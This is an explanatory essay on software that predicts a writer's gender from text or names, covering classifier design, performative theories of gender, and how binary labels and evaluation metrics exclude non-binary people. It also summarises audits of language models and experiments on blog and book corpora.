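# Predicting Gender from Text: Binary Classifiers, the Performative View of Gender and the Exclusion of Non-Binary People

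## What gender classification from text is and what "gender" can mean

Gender classification from text uses a program to assign a gender, almost always one of two, to a writer based on their writing or the name they write under. In *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) tested three such programs on a Reddit comment by a non-binary author, meaning someone whose gender is not exclusively man or woman. The comment's author wrote, "I use she/her and he/him but not they/them". uClassify, a web service that sorts text into categories, and Readable, a commercial service for analysing prose, both returned "female". Gender Guesser, a free program on the website Hacker Factor, returned "weak female".

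None of these programs could have returned the right answer. uClassify has two possible outputs. Readable adds "neutral", and Gender Guesser adds "unknown" and weak versions of its other answers, but these extra outputs describe the strength of the evidence, not the writer's gender. According to Hacker Factor's *Gender Guesser*, a weak score may even mean that the writer is European, because the program's word weights suit American English.

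A binary gender classifier is a program that assigns each person to one of two categories, man or woman. It produces an ascribed gender, which is a gender that another person or a program assigns to someone. A person's self-identified gender is the one they state when asked.

### What the programs take as input

A text-based predictor uses the words and style of what someone has written. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, built an early one, and its design is still the easiest to follow. The researchers start with documents that each carry a training label, the category from which the program is to learn, here "male" or "female". The program turns every document into a list of numbers, each giving the frequency of one feature. Koppel and colleagues used 1,081 features: 405 function words (words such as "the", "for" and "with",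 which carry grammar more than topic), plus punctuation marks, parts of speech and short sequences of them. A learning algorithm then gives each feature a weight, and keeps adjusting the weights when it gets a training document wrong. For a new document with feature frequencies x₁ to xₙ, the program computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and returns "female" if the score is above a threshold and "male" if it is not. Every document falls on one side or the other. That is a property of the arithmetic, and it would hold if the writers were of five genders or none.

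Name-based predictors work from a first or full name. Most look the name up in a table of how often people of each sex have it. Others estimate a probability. For example, *chicksexer*, a free Python package on PyPI, returns 0.997 for male and 0.003 for female when given "John Smith". The two figures sum to one, so doubt about a name can only appear as a mixture of male and female. "Andrea" is a man's name in some countries and a woman's in others, and the gender usually associated with "Leslie" has changed over time, so some predictors also consider country or year of birth.

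A username-based predictor searches an account handle for names or letter sequences that suggest a gender. It can use the "anna" in "anna_lopez88" but finds very little in "quietfox". Genderify was a service that offered to identify gender from a name, an email address or a username. Some predictors can abstain, or return no answer, when there is little evidence.

### Who uses them, and why

Advertisers want to reach people by gender, even on platforms that do not ask users for it. When Twitter began to sell gender targeting in 2012, it inferred gender from public signals such as profile names and the accounts a person followed, as Underwood (2012) explained in *Gender targeting for Promoted Products*. Her example was a beauty brand that wants to show new cosmetics to women and not to men who are unlikely to be interested. Where Twitter could not predict users' gender reliably, it made no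 prediction, and advertisers could not target those users by gender. Twitter is now X, and its help page for advertisers, *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, still offers a choice of any gender, males or females. Chatbot operators may be the next to offer gender targeting. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, note that these operators are introducing sponsored placements, which makes long conversation histories commercially valuable.

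Social researchers have a different and probably better reason to infer gender. To find out whether women in science get fewer citations than men, they need the gender of many authors, which bibliographic databases seldom record. Most research on such gaps therefore infers gender from names, according to *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière, 2025). *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026), for example, sorts first names from the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex into men, women and unknown. Readers of the final percentages may never notice the choices this sorting involves. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) counts names that belong mostly to men as men's names, and cautions that its categories classify names and do not record anyone's identity.

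Forensic linguists often have to describe the unknown writer of a threatening or abusive message. In the best-known case, recounted in *Authorship profiling in a forensic context* (Nini, 2017), a kidnapper's letter contained the phrase "devil's strip", which pointed to Akron, Ohio. That phrase was a clue to the writer's region, but investigators with too many suspects or too few would also like to know the writer's gender. It is doubtful that the usual programs suit this task. In *Developing forensic authorship profiling*, Nini (2019) objects that some computational techniques are opaque and need large amounts of data, and that a pattern found in other kinds of writing may not hold in a threatening letter.

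Bias audits use the same technology to find out whether a text reveals gender when it should not. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaced the pronouns and titles in letters for medical residency applicants with female ones, then trained classifiers to test whether the applicant's gender could still be detected. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses a classifier to label stories written by language models as about a male subject, a female subject or neither, which shows what gender the model gave an invented persona. Both audits classify the person described, not the writer, and an invented persona has no self-identified gender for the label to contradict. The ethics paper *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) asks researchers to leave gender out unless their question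 requires it, and accepts bias checks as a case where it is necessary.

### From stylistics to general language models

The research began as a question about style. In May 2000 the computer scientist Shlomo Argamon asked a linguistics mailing list for work on gender in written text, noting that most of the sociolinguistic research he knew of was about speech (Argamon, 2000, *Refs on Gender variation in written text?*). Some scholars had argued that formal prose should show no difference between men and women. The 2002 study, which Argamon co-wrote, examined this harder case using books and articles from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English.

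A follow-up paper in 2003 led to a simplified public version, the Gender Genie. Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor copied its word lists and weights into Gender Guesser, so the program that returned "weak female" in the 2023 audit derives directly from this research. Meanwhile, the researchers moved on to blogs. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues added content words to the style features, but warned that what people write about may reflect the situation in which the texts were collected, and that a program that relies on topic may do worse elsewhere.

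Later systems do not use a hand-made feature list. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) uses an embedding model to convert Reddit comments into numbers that reflect how their words are used, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers. General language models need no special training for the task. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which ChatGPT users stated their own demographics, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, to infer gender, age and country from the rest. Such a model can also give reasons. In one example from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model guesses that a Reddit author is a man and cites "buddies" and "city boys" as evidence.

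Using a general model changes what determines which writing counts as male or female. In 2002, this depended on a labelled collection that other researchers could inspect. A general model learns its associations from an enormous body of text that nobody labelled for this purpose, and the prompt supplies the categories. Adding "non-binary" to the possible answers takes only one word, but that doesn't ensure the model can use the category sensibly.

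### Sex, gender and three views of what to measure

Sex refers to a person's chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and secondary sex characteristics. Gender covers a person's sense of self and the behaviour and traits that a culture attaches to being a man, a woman or something else. Biomedical and feminist researchers drew this distinction in the late 1960s and 1970s. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) further separates gender identity, which is how people experience their own gender, from gender expression, which is how they present themselves through clothing, hair or mannerisms.

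A cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at birth, and a transgender person's does not. Non-binary people include those whose gender changes (genderfluid) and those who have none (agender), and many non-binary people also call themselves transgender. Pronouns do not reliably show whether someone is non-binary, because some non-binary people use "he" or "she", as the Reddit author did, and some people who use "they" are not non-binary. Misgendering someone means referring to them or classifying them as a gender that is not theirs. Dev and colleagues add that this vocabulary is Western and English and does not accurately describe identities such as the Muxes of Oaxaca or the Jogappas of Karnataka.

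A piece of writing is at most a sample of the writer's expression. Yet the programs usually label the writer with a term for sex, "male" or "female", and their users often read the label as the writer's identity. Whether that reading is justified depends on how one defines gender. Larson describes three views of gender and holds that none is right for every purpose.

The folk view is the everyday belief that gender is the same thing as sex and has two natural categories. A survey that asks for "Gender" and offers "male" and "female" is based on this belief. On this view, each writer belongs to one category or the other, a classifier uses the writer's words or name as clues to which one, and an error is a wrong guess about a plain fact. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière compare name-based prediction to sexing a fledgling or estimating the sex of a skeleton, which captures this logic well.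 They also see a mistake in it, because the table records a property of the name and the program assigns that property to the person. Larson still finds the folk view useful for research on how people's language relates to their own idea of their gender.

The performative view, which draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, holds that gender is produced by repeated acts, including speech, that follow and reinforce social norms. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) call gender "a doing" in *A Cracked Mirror*. On this view, a classifier measures how closely a text follows the conventions that a community associates with men or with women. Writers can follow, mix or defy those conventions, so the score describes the text but does not establish the writer's identity.

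Social psychologists developed the trait-inventory view. They assume a masculine and a feminine pole, list the traits that cluster around each, and place people by how closely they fit. The standard instrument is the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire that Sandra Bem published in 1974. It associates self-reliance, independence and athleticism with masculinity, and loyalty, sympathy and sensitivity with femininity. A classifier based on this view would estimate traits, using questionnaire scores as training labels. Larson suggests that this might suit a company with a product for independent, athletic people, which could then ignore its customers' gender. One obstacle is getting the writers to fill in the questionnaire. Another is that the inventory preserves the stereotypes of the early 1970s. Women's masculinity scores rose steadily in the years after its publication, more plausibly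 because the inventory had become outdated than because women had become more masculine.

### How to score a classifier

The same output can be right on one view of gender and wrong on another, so a score means little without knowing where the labels came from. The bloggers studied by Argamon and colleagues had reported their own gender. Koppel and colleagues used labels already in the British National Corpus, and Larson complains that they did not explain how the labels were assigned. Sometimes ascribed gender is the proper target. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) aims to approximate the gender that a typical user of the programming forum would perceive from a name and a country, because that perception is what could bias the user's behaviour. A predictor built for that purpose should reproduce users' mistakes, so it would be a poor guide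 to how the forum's members identify.

Suppose the labels are self-identified genders, and a tester runs a binary gender classifier on 210 people. The counts in this table are invented.

| Self-identified gender | Program returns "man" | Program returns "woman" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Women | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Non-binary people | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Among the men and women, it is (108 + 48) / 200, or 78%. This figure has to be judged against a baseline, the score of some trivial rule. Always answering "man" would score 120 / 200, or 60%, so the classifier gains 18 percentage points over that baseline. Precision is the share of the people given a label who belong under it. Of the 60 men and women labelled as women, 48 were women, so precision for that label is 80%. Recall is the share of a group that the classifier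 labels correctly. It is 90% for men (108 of 120) but only 60% for women (48 of 80), a gap that the accuracy figure does not show.

Adding the ten non-binary people lowers accuracy to 156 / 210, about 74%. Recall for them is zero, and better weights cannot raise it because the program cannot output a correct label for them. A classifier can thus be wrong about every member of a small group while its accuracy falls by less than four points. Accuracy does not drop at all if the tester leaves the group out, which happens automatically when the test set has only two labels.

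A classifier that gives no label in hard cases will usually look more accurate on the people it does label, so its accuracy should be reported with the share of people it labelled. Withholding a label can spare a non-binary person a wrong one, but it does not count them as non-binary.

These measures count every error equally, even though errors differ in their consequences. Representational harm comes from depicting a group falsely or demeaningly, or from leaving it out, as a program does when it has no output for non-binary people. Allocative harm comes from withholding a resource or opportunity from a group, as would happen if an employer showed a job advertisement only to accounts that a classifier had marked as male.

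## The theoretical case: gender as something people do

Measuring a classifier's accuracy, precision or recall assumes that each writer already has a gender, which the program identifies correctly or incorrectly. People who hold the folk view of gender take this for granted, but the philosophers and sociologists who developed the performative view deny it, or at least think it is too simple. If they are right, a classifier's output does not mean what its users think it means, even when it matches the gender the writer would give.

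### Butler on performance and performativity

In *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* (1988), Judith Butler takes up Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one. Butler argues that gender is "an identity instituted through a stylized repetition of acts", such as gesturing, dressing and talking in certain ways, and that the repetition creates the impression of an inner core that causes the acts. People usually explain it the other way round, treating the acts as expressions of a gender that was there already, so that a woman moves in a feminine way because she is a woman.

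Punishment helps to keep people repeating gendered acts. Butler compares seeing a transvestite on stage, where the audience may applaud, with seeing the same person in the next seat on a bus, where the sight can provoke fear or violence. Theatregoers can tell themselves that this is only an act, but bus passengers have no such convention to rely on. In Butler's view, the person on the bus has a gender as real as that of anyone who meets social expectations.

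If acts make gender identity, as Butler argues, there is no prior identity for classifiers to detect. Nor can an observer call some acts misleading, because that would require comparing them with an identity they were supposed to express. Butler therefore concludes that genders "can be neither true nor false".

Many readers of Butler's next book, *Gender Trouble* (1990), took it to mean that people choose their gender. In *Bodies That Matter* (1993), Butler describes this misreading as the idea that one wakes up, picks a gender from the closet, wears it for the day and puts it back at night. Butler accepts some of the blame, having used drag as an example, and responds by distinguishing performance from performativity. A performance is a bounded act by someone who exists before it, while performativity is the repetition of norms that "precede, constrain, and exceed the performer".

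The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does what it describes, such as "I pronounce you man and wife". Butler's example is "It's a girl!" The sentence sounds like a report, but it also starts a process in which other people treat the child as a girl and she has to keep following the norm to count as a proper person. Nobody follows the norm perfectly, and because it survives only through repetition, people can change it by repeating it differently, as activists did when they took over the insult "queer". This differs from the everyday use of "performative" to mean insincere, which Honig, in *Performativity*, describes as a recent narrowing of the word.

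Philosophers have questioned how much freedom Butler's account leaves people. The essay *Power Trouble* argues that *Gender Trouble* is stuck between determinism, in which norms fix what people do, and voluntarism, in which people do as they please. In the essay's view, Butler's later idea that people cite norms links individuals to the norms that produce them. This idea seems about right for writing, at least, because people draw on existing ways of writing but their sex doesn't dictate which ones they use.

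Butler also holds that sex itself is socially constructed. *Judith Butler on Gender Performativity* (Kakoliris, 2025) treats this as central to the theory, but the case against classifiers does not depend on this claim.

### West and Zimmerman on sex, sex category and gender

The sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman reached a similar position by studying everyday encounters. *Doing Gender* (1987) separates three things that a label such as "female" combines. Sex is a classification by agreed biological criteria, such as genitals or chromosomes. Sex category is how people classify someone in everyday life, as a man or a woman, based on appearance because they can rarely check the biology. Gender is the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what others consider appropriate for one's sex category.

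West and Zimmerman's main case is Agnes, whom the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had studied. She grew up as a boy, began living as a woman at 17 and had surgery several years later. Agnes had to learn deliberately what other women did without thinking. From her fiancé's criticisms of other women, for example, she learned not to insist on having her way and not to offer her opinions. Yet she did not have to live up to an ideal of femininity for other people to accept her as a woman. West and Zimmerman point out that people can find a woman unfeminine without doubting that she is a woman.

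A text-based predictor loses this distinction because it assigns a label for sex directly from how someone writes. It labels a woman "male" if her prose is unfeminine by the standards of its training data. West and Zimmerman criticised an earlier form of this shortcut, in which survey researchers recorded respondents' gender from their voices on the telephone.

People also take shortcuts when they judge gender. If someone can pass as a member of a category, others normally treat them as one unless something rules it out. West and Zimmerman quote a customer who could not tell whether a salesperson in a computer shop was a man or a woman. She considered the person's skin, chest, shoulders, hands and voice, left without an answer, and still remembered her unease a couple of years later. Like a binary classifier, she tried to use these features to place the person in one of two categories, but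 she could leave the question open.

People do gender when they act knowing that others may judge the act as a man's or a woman's, whether or not they conform to expectations. West and Zimmerman retell the story of a young engineer who designed an aeroplane and whose colleagues urged her to skip its first flight. She flew anyway, hosted the customary all-male dinner afterwards, and left after the first toasts, "like a lady". By the same reasoning, a woman who writes a blunt memo is doing gender as much as one who writes a gentle memo, because her colleagues may hold the bluntness against her as a woman. A program that counts words can measure how blunt the memo is, but not how her colleagues judge her for it.

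West and Zimmerman explain how others maintain the categories of women and men, but they say much less about non-binary people, who belong to neither. Although they mention cultures that recognise more than two sexes, they write that people are always women or men unless they shift from one category to the other.

### Eckert on how speech points to gender

The linguist Penelope Eckert worked out what "doing" gender could mean for particular features of speech. She began by observing, in a 1989 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Language Variation and Change*, that differences between men's and women's speech depend on gender and only indirectly on sex, but that linguists kept "correlating variables with sex rather than gender differences".

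In her later account, a feature of speech has a range of related social meanings rather than a fixed one. An English speaker who pronounces the final "t" of a word very distinctly may come across as educated, careful, prim or annoyed, depending on the occasion and the speaker's other behaviour. Speakers combine such features into styles, and the styles create personae, or recognisable social types such as the tough guy or the model student. A community may expect some personae more of men and others more of women. The feature is therefore linked to gender only indirectly, through the stance or quality it conveys and then the persona it helps create.

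The textbook *Language and Gender* gives an example of how loose the last link can be. A small boy swaggers behind his father with his chest out, trying to be a man, though his father is probably not swaggering. The boy has built a persona from what he admires in his father rather than copying what his father does.

Eckert (2019) places this kind of variation at the performative extreme of linguistic meaning, far from words that simply refer to things. Exclamation marks in work emails, for example, can signal warmth, which is part of the persona of the helpful colleague, and some workplaces expect that persona more of women. A program that learns to count exclamation marks as evidence for "female" ignores both the warmth and the persona, so it will probably misclassify a man who answers customer complaints for a living.

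### The argument against classifiers, step by step

These writers were not discussing software that reads text, but their work supports a four-step argument against treating a classifier's output as the writer's gender:

1. People make gender through repeated acts that follow or break social norms.
2. Speaking and writing are among those acts.
3. A classifier learns the average acts of the people given each training label.
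4. Its score therefore measures how close a text comes to that average, and not a fact about the writer.

The claim that people make gender through acts has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which is hard to dispute, holds that people present themselves as men or women through conduct, and that others enforce the norms for it. West and Zimmerman cite a four-year-old boy who struggled with the clasp of a necklace but refused an adult's help putting it on, saying that necklaces are for girls. When the adult suggested that he could be a king, he answered, "I'm not a king. I'm a boy." Butler's strong version holds that there is no gender apart from such acts. It is unclear what observation could refute that. Davis (2017), in *Sociology, Theory, and the Feminist Sociological Canon*, asks whether West and Zimmerman's theory is a description of social life or a testable explanation,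 and finds that much of the research using the theory has misapplied it.

Language also seems to be among these acts, though not every word is. West and Zimmerman draw on Pamela Fishman's recordings of conversations between heterosexual partners, in which the women had to ask more questions and fill more silences. This was work, but it looked like part of women's nature. It is less plausible that anyone writes "the" to be masculine. Performativity does not require intention, as Butler could reply, but the frequency of "the" also depends on topic and genre. How far gender norms explain a given feature has to be determined case by case. A text also lacks the body, clothing and voice that figure heavily in these theories.

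The claim about averages needs the most correction, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier counts two things per 1,000 words: personal pronouns (p) and the word "the" (t). In an invented training collection, texts by women average 90 pronouns and 50 uses of "the", and texts by men average 70 of each. The simplest classifier chooses the nearer average:

score = (distance from the men's average)² − (distance from the women's average)²

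A positive score means "woman". When multiplied out, the squares of p and t cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the same kind as the one in the Koppel study:

score = 40 × (p − t − 20)

| Text | Pronouns | "The" | Squared distance from women's average | Squared distance from men's average | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 82 | 56 | 100 | 340 | 240 | Woman |
| Business report | 65 | 80 | 1,525 | 125 | −1,400 | Man |
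| Text messages | 150 | 0 | 6,100 | 11,300 | 5,200 | Woman |

The blog post is close to the women's average and gets a modest score. The text messages are far from both averages and get by far the highest score. A high score thus means that a text lies far to one side of a boundary, not that it is typical of women's writing. Most real classifiers look directly for weights that separate the two sets of labels instead of computing averages, but the same thing happens in any weighted sum. The third step should therefore say that a classifier learns what separates the labelled groups in one collection, a claim that depends on arithmetic and needs no theory of gender.

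The conclusion is right that a score describes a text in relation to other texts, but "not a fact about the writer" goes too far, because a fact about a text can be evidence about its writer. If 80% of people with a certain score call themselves women, it is reasonable to predict that the next person with that score does too, provided that person comes from a similar population. This holds even if people have no inner gender, as the strong version of the theory claims, because the prediction is only about what the person would say when asked.

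### What follows and what does not

The output "female" would be more accurate if it read something like "on the features counted, this text resembles the texts labelled female in this collection more than those labelled male". If the label differs from the gender a writer states, that is no reason to doubt the writer. We should not expect adding a third average, for non-binary people, to solve the problem either, because not being exclusively men or women is no reason for them to write alike.

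The theory gives a reason to expect prediction to succeed for most people, since norms backed by punishment make conduct regular and therefore predictable. Eckert, in *Coding for Gender and Sexuality*, grants that names, clothing, hair, demeanour and voice provide so many cues that assigning research participants to "male" or "female" is "unproblematic in most cases". But she is talking about people whom a researcher has met, and a text-based predictor has none of those cues.

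The theory is also compatible with using two categories. The queer linguistics chapter *Opposites Attract* (2014) accepts binaries when researchers use them carefully and pay attention to how speakers in that setting understand them. Two categories may be enough, for example, when the target is the gender readers perceive, as in the StackOverflow study.

### Objections and replies

If a program labels far more people correctly than the baseline would, writing and gender are connected. Butler can accept this, because people under pressure to act like women will tend to write in ways expected of women, whether or not an inner femininity also influences them. We would expect a correlation under either explanation, social pressure or inner femininity, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which is right.

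Following the same writers across situations would give better evidence. If a writer's score changes greatly between a love letter and a tax query, the program is not measuring a fixed trait. Even this would not prove the strong version of the performative view, since someone could have a settled gender and express it only sometimes.

Some of the most serious criticism of Butler has come from trans writers. In *Second Skins* (1998), Jay Prosser objected that a theory that prizes disrupting gender has little room for transsexual people who simply want to be men or women and whose main aim is to change their bodies. In *Whipping Girl* (2007), the biologist Julia Serano described a "subconscious sex", a person's deep sense of which sex their body ought to be, as distinct from how masculine or feminine their behaviour is. Someone who has had this sense since childhood, despite every social pressure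 against it, may reasonably doubt that social pressure produced it.

Butler had already denied that gender is only what people perform. *Bodies That Matter* describes gender as neither a purely inner truth nor a surface appearance, and adds that a performance can conceal what a person cannot perform. I doubt this would satisfy Serano, who puts the inner sense of gender first.

 

This disagreement matters little for classifiers. If Serano is right, a writer has a gender that exists before any text, but it is separate from masculine or feminine behaviour, and a text can show only behaviour. Prose would then be even less closely tied to identity. The case against reading the output as the writer's gender therefore does not depend on the strong version of the theory.

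A harder problem is what makes a gender label correct. In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) are guided by Butler's theory and also endorse Larson's rule that self-identification should be the "gold standard" for assigning people to gender categories. If there is no inner fact about gender, it is not obvious what a self-description could be right about. One answer is that saying "I'm non-binary" is one of the acts that make a gender, and not a report on something hidden. But writing a blog post is also such an act, so it is unclear why the statement should outrank the post.

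The best reason is ethical, because the statement, unlike the blog post, shows how the person wants others to classify them. Butler makes a similar argument on political grounds, that people need to claim names such as "women" and "queer" even though nobody fully controls what those names mean. Self-identification is thus a defensible standard for testing classifiers, but it rests on respect for the person classified, which the performative view does not by itself require.

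### How often researchers state a theory of gender

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by explaining what they mean by gender. To find out how many do, Devinney and colleagues reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They collected 126 papers in mid-2020, mostly from the bibliography of an earlier survey. In September 2021 they searched three databases for newer work, found 85 suitable papers and drew a random sample of 50. They categorised each paper by how it defined gender and what it used as a sign of gender in practice. A paper could fall into several categories.

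| How the papers treat gender | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Do not clearly define gender | 62 | 24 |
| Give no framework from which to infer a definition | 7 | 2 |
| Acknowledge gender as varying or socially constructed | 2 | 4 |
| Include non-binary genders in concept and method | 1 | 4 |
| Include people other than cisgender men and women in concept and method | 1 | 7 |

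Across both rounds, 159 of the 176 papers, or 90%, considered only men and women. The share fell from 94% to 82% between rounds, but Devinney and colleagues gathered the two sets differently, which may explain some of the fall. The share without a clear definition hardly changed, from 49% to 48%. About a fifth of the papers in the first set and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not adapt their methods.

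Researchers usually defended using two gender categories as necessary for compatibility with existing datasets. One paper gave this reason and added that readers should not take the choice as a rejection of non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues call it a clear rejection anyway. That seems harsh on researchers who did not create the datasets, but the practice perpetuates itself, because each new binary study gives later studies another reason to use two categories.

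Intending to include non-binary people is not enough either. In earlier work on news text, Devinney and colleagues created a category for gendered language about people other than men and women, but it mainly captured language about mixed groups of men and women. The articles contained almost nothing about non-binary people. The researchers checked early enough to add texts that did.

The review covers research on bias, not gender classifiers, and only six of its papers used authors' gender as their measure, so its percentages cannot be applied directly to classifiers. Still, the researchers it covers had chosen to focus on gender, and it would be surprising if people who build classifiers for advertising had thought harder about how to define it.

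### An audit of language models based on performativity

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) turned the theory into measurements. They reasoned that if language helps determine which genders people can imagine, a model trained on that language may have learned the same limits. They tested 16 openly available models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3, by giving each one the start of a sentence and calculating the probability it assigned to various endings.

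One set of sentences began "The person who has testosterone is". Others named one of nine other sex characteristics instead of testosterone. The possible endings were "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans. Every model always ranked either "a man" or "a woman" as the most probable ending. For comparison, Hafner and colleagues also tried 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model, from a family released by Google, consistently gave all five gender terms other than "a man" and "a woman" a lower probability than the typical unrelated noun.

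Hafner and colleagues then scored how strongly each model associated male characteristics with "a man" and female ones with "a woman", as in the folk view, compared with all other pairings. All the scores were positive, ranging from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral-8x7B, which has nearly 800 times as many parameters. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and score, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

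Part of this score may reflect how rare the words are. "Genderqueer" is an uncommon ending for any sentence. A second measure deals with that by comparing the same ending after two matched beginnings:

log P("a woman" after "estrogen") − log P("a woman" after "testosterone")

A positive value means that the female characteristic makes "a woman" more likely. The rarity of the ending cancels out. On this measure, too, "a man" mostly went with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones, and this pattern was more consistent in larger models. The other terms showed no stable pattern in the larger models.

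It is debatable how much of this is a fault. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model that ranks "a man" first has the frequencies right. But it is a mistake to apply that frequency to an individual as if it were a definition. Testosterone doesn't define someone as a man either, since women's bodies also produce it.

The results on illness are more worrying. Hafner and colleagues completed sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with 110 names of illnesses, and compared the probabilities with those for "a man". The transgender and non-binary terms consistently shifted the models towards mental illnesses more than physical ones. For "a woman", the same shift appeared in the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Some of these associations could reflect real differences in health, or the many articles about them, and the audit did not compare them with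 medical evidence. But others look plainly spurious. Mixtral, for instance, assigned a lower probability to parasitic worm infections for people described with the transgender and non-binary terms.

These models are now old, and the audit examined the probabilities of single phrases, not the answers of a chat assistant. It did not test whether any model could guess a writer's gender. But it helps explain why adding "non-binary" to the possible answers may not be enough. A model that initially assigns the word a low probability for any person will need unusually strong evidence before it outputs that answer, and on the performative view, ordinary prose seldom contains such evidence.

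## Corpus experiments: what word-based classifiers learn

By 2002, programs could classify writers as men or women with about 80% accuracy. Writing therefore carries some information about gender, at least as the makers of the datasets recorded it. It is less clear what kind of information this is, so researchers have trained classifiers on large collections of text and examined which words influence the predictions and which writers the classifiers mislabel.

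### Building a text-based predictor

Researchers build most text-based predictors much as Koppel and colleagues did. They collect writing by authors labelled by gender, count the words and fit a weight to each one. They then test the model on authors whose writing they did not use in the fitting.

The most common model, logistic regression, also adds up weighted counts, but it treats the sum as log-odds, a scale on which zero means an even chance, and converts it into a probability:

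P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a model has a weight of +0.4 for "lol" and −1.5 for "nba", where positive weights favour "woman". These weights are invented. A woman writes about a basketball game, using "lol" twice and "nba" once, and none of her other words has any weight:

log-odds = (2 × 0.4) + (1 × −1.5) = −0.7

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.33

The program gives her a 33% chance of being a woman and returns "man". If she had written "lol" twice more, her log-odds would have risen to +0.1 and her chance to 52%, and the program would have returned "woman". One mention of basketball outweighs three uses of "lol" because, in this imaginary training data, far more men than women wrote about the sport. The weights may summarize those authors fairly and still give the wrong answer for her.

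A model that weighs thousands of words can also learn chance patterns. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, give the example of a word such as "John" that men in the training data happen to use three times and women never. Without regularisation, a model would assign a probability close to 1 that anyone who wrote "John" was a man. Regularisation pulls all the weights towards zero, so a word needs a lot of evidence to get a large weight. Testing on held-out authors shows whether the weights also work for new people, but not whether the labels were right, because the held-out authors were labelled in the same way.

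### How labels build in the answer

Twitter profiles did not state users' gender, so researchers who wanted tweets labelled by gender needed another source for the labels. In 2010, according to Larson, Delip Rao and colleagues collected about 500 users of each gender, starting from accounts connected with sororities, fraternities, and men's and women's hygiene products. Their classifier linked women with emoticons, ellipses and stretched spellings such as "nooo waaay". The only words it linked strongly with men were "yeah" and "yea".

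This method selects people who have already shown an interest in something meant for one gender, and many of them were probably American students. The classifier may therefore have learned how people around sororities write rather than how women in general write. Held-out testing would not reveal this, since the test users came from the same places. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, warn that results from people with a strong gender identity may not hold for a more random sample.

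Researchers can also build their assumptions about gender into the data when they infer a writer's gender from the text. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, had coders decide each blogger's gender from first names, nicknames, explicit statements and words such as "wife" or "boyfriend". They kept only bloggers whose gender seemed unambiguous. A woman who mentioned her wife could easily have been labelled a man, and a blogger who gave few conventional signs of gender would have been excluded.

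Profile fields have the apparent advantage that bloggers fill them in themselves, but Larson points out that studies using them did not report which options the sites offered, how many people left the field blank, or how the researchers dealt with people posing as another gender. If a site offered only "male" and "female", a non-binary blogger had to either choose one, which put a wrong label in the dataset, or leave the field blank, which left them out of it.

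### From published books to blogs

Koppel and colleagues inferred the gender of authors in the British National Corpus with about 80% accuracy. The same techniques separated fiction from non-fiction with about 98% accuracy, so genre was much easier to detect in these texts than gender. Features typical of women's writing were also typical of fiction, and those typical of men's writing were also typical of non-fiction. According to Herring and Paolillo, Koppel and colleagues built separate models for fiction and non-fiction, and accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the distinction.

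The program may still have been detecting more than genre. In 2003 Argamon, Koppel and colleagues reported in *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* that, within both fiction and non-fiction, women used more pronouns and men used more determiners such as "the". But these categories are very broad. Non-fiction includes both memoirs and engineering manuals, and if women write more of the memoirs, a difference between kinds of book will still look like a difference between men and women.

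Blogs offered far more text, in a less formal style. For *Mining the Blogosphere* (2007), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues collected blogs in August 2004 from people who had stated their age and gender. They deleted surplus blogs until each age group had as many men as women, which left 19,320 blogs and more than 140 million words. Always giving the same answer would therefore score 50%. Their better algorithm scored 80.5%, using function words and the 1,000 words most informative about gender. Men wrote more about politics, religion, business and the internet, and women more about home life, conversations and romance.

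Most of what distinguished women's blogs also distinguished young people's blogs. Argamon and colleagues examined 316 words that were informative about both age and gender. Every word that women used more, except "husband", was also used more by teenagers than by people over 30. The corpus had been balanced so that the women were no younger than the men. Even so, a program that adds up these words will tend to shift a teenage boy's score towards "female" and a middle-aged woman's towards "male".

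Topic and style were just as hard to separate. Argamon and colleagues found that the effects of topic essentially disappeared when they controlled for style, as did the effects of style when they controlled for topic. They could not tell whether bloggers' topics determined their style or something else, such as a preferred genre, determined both.

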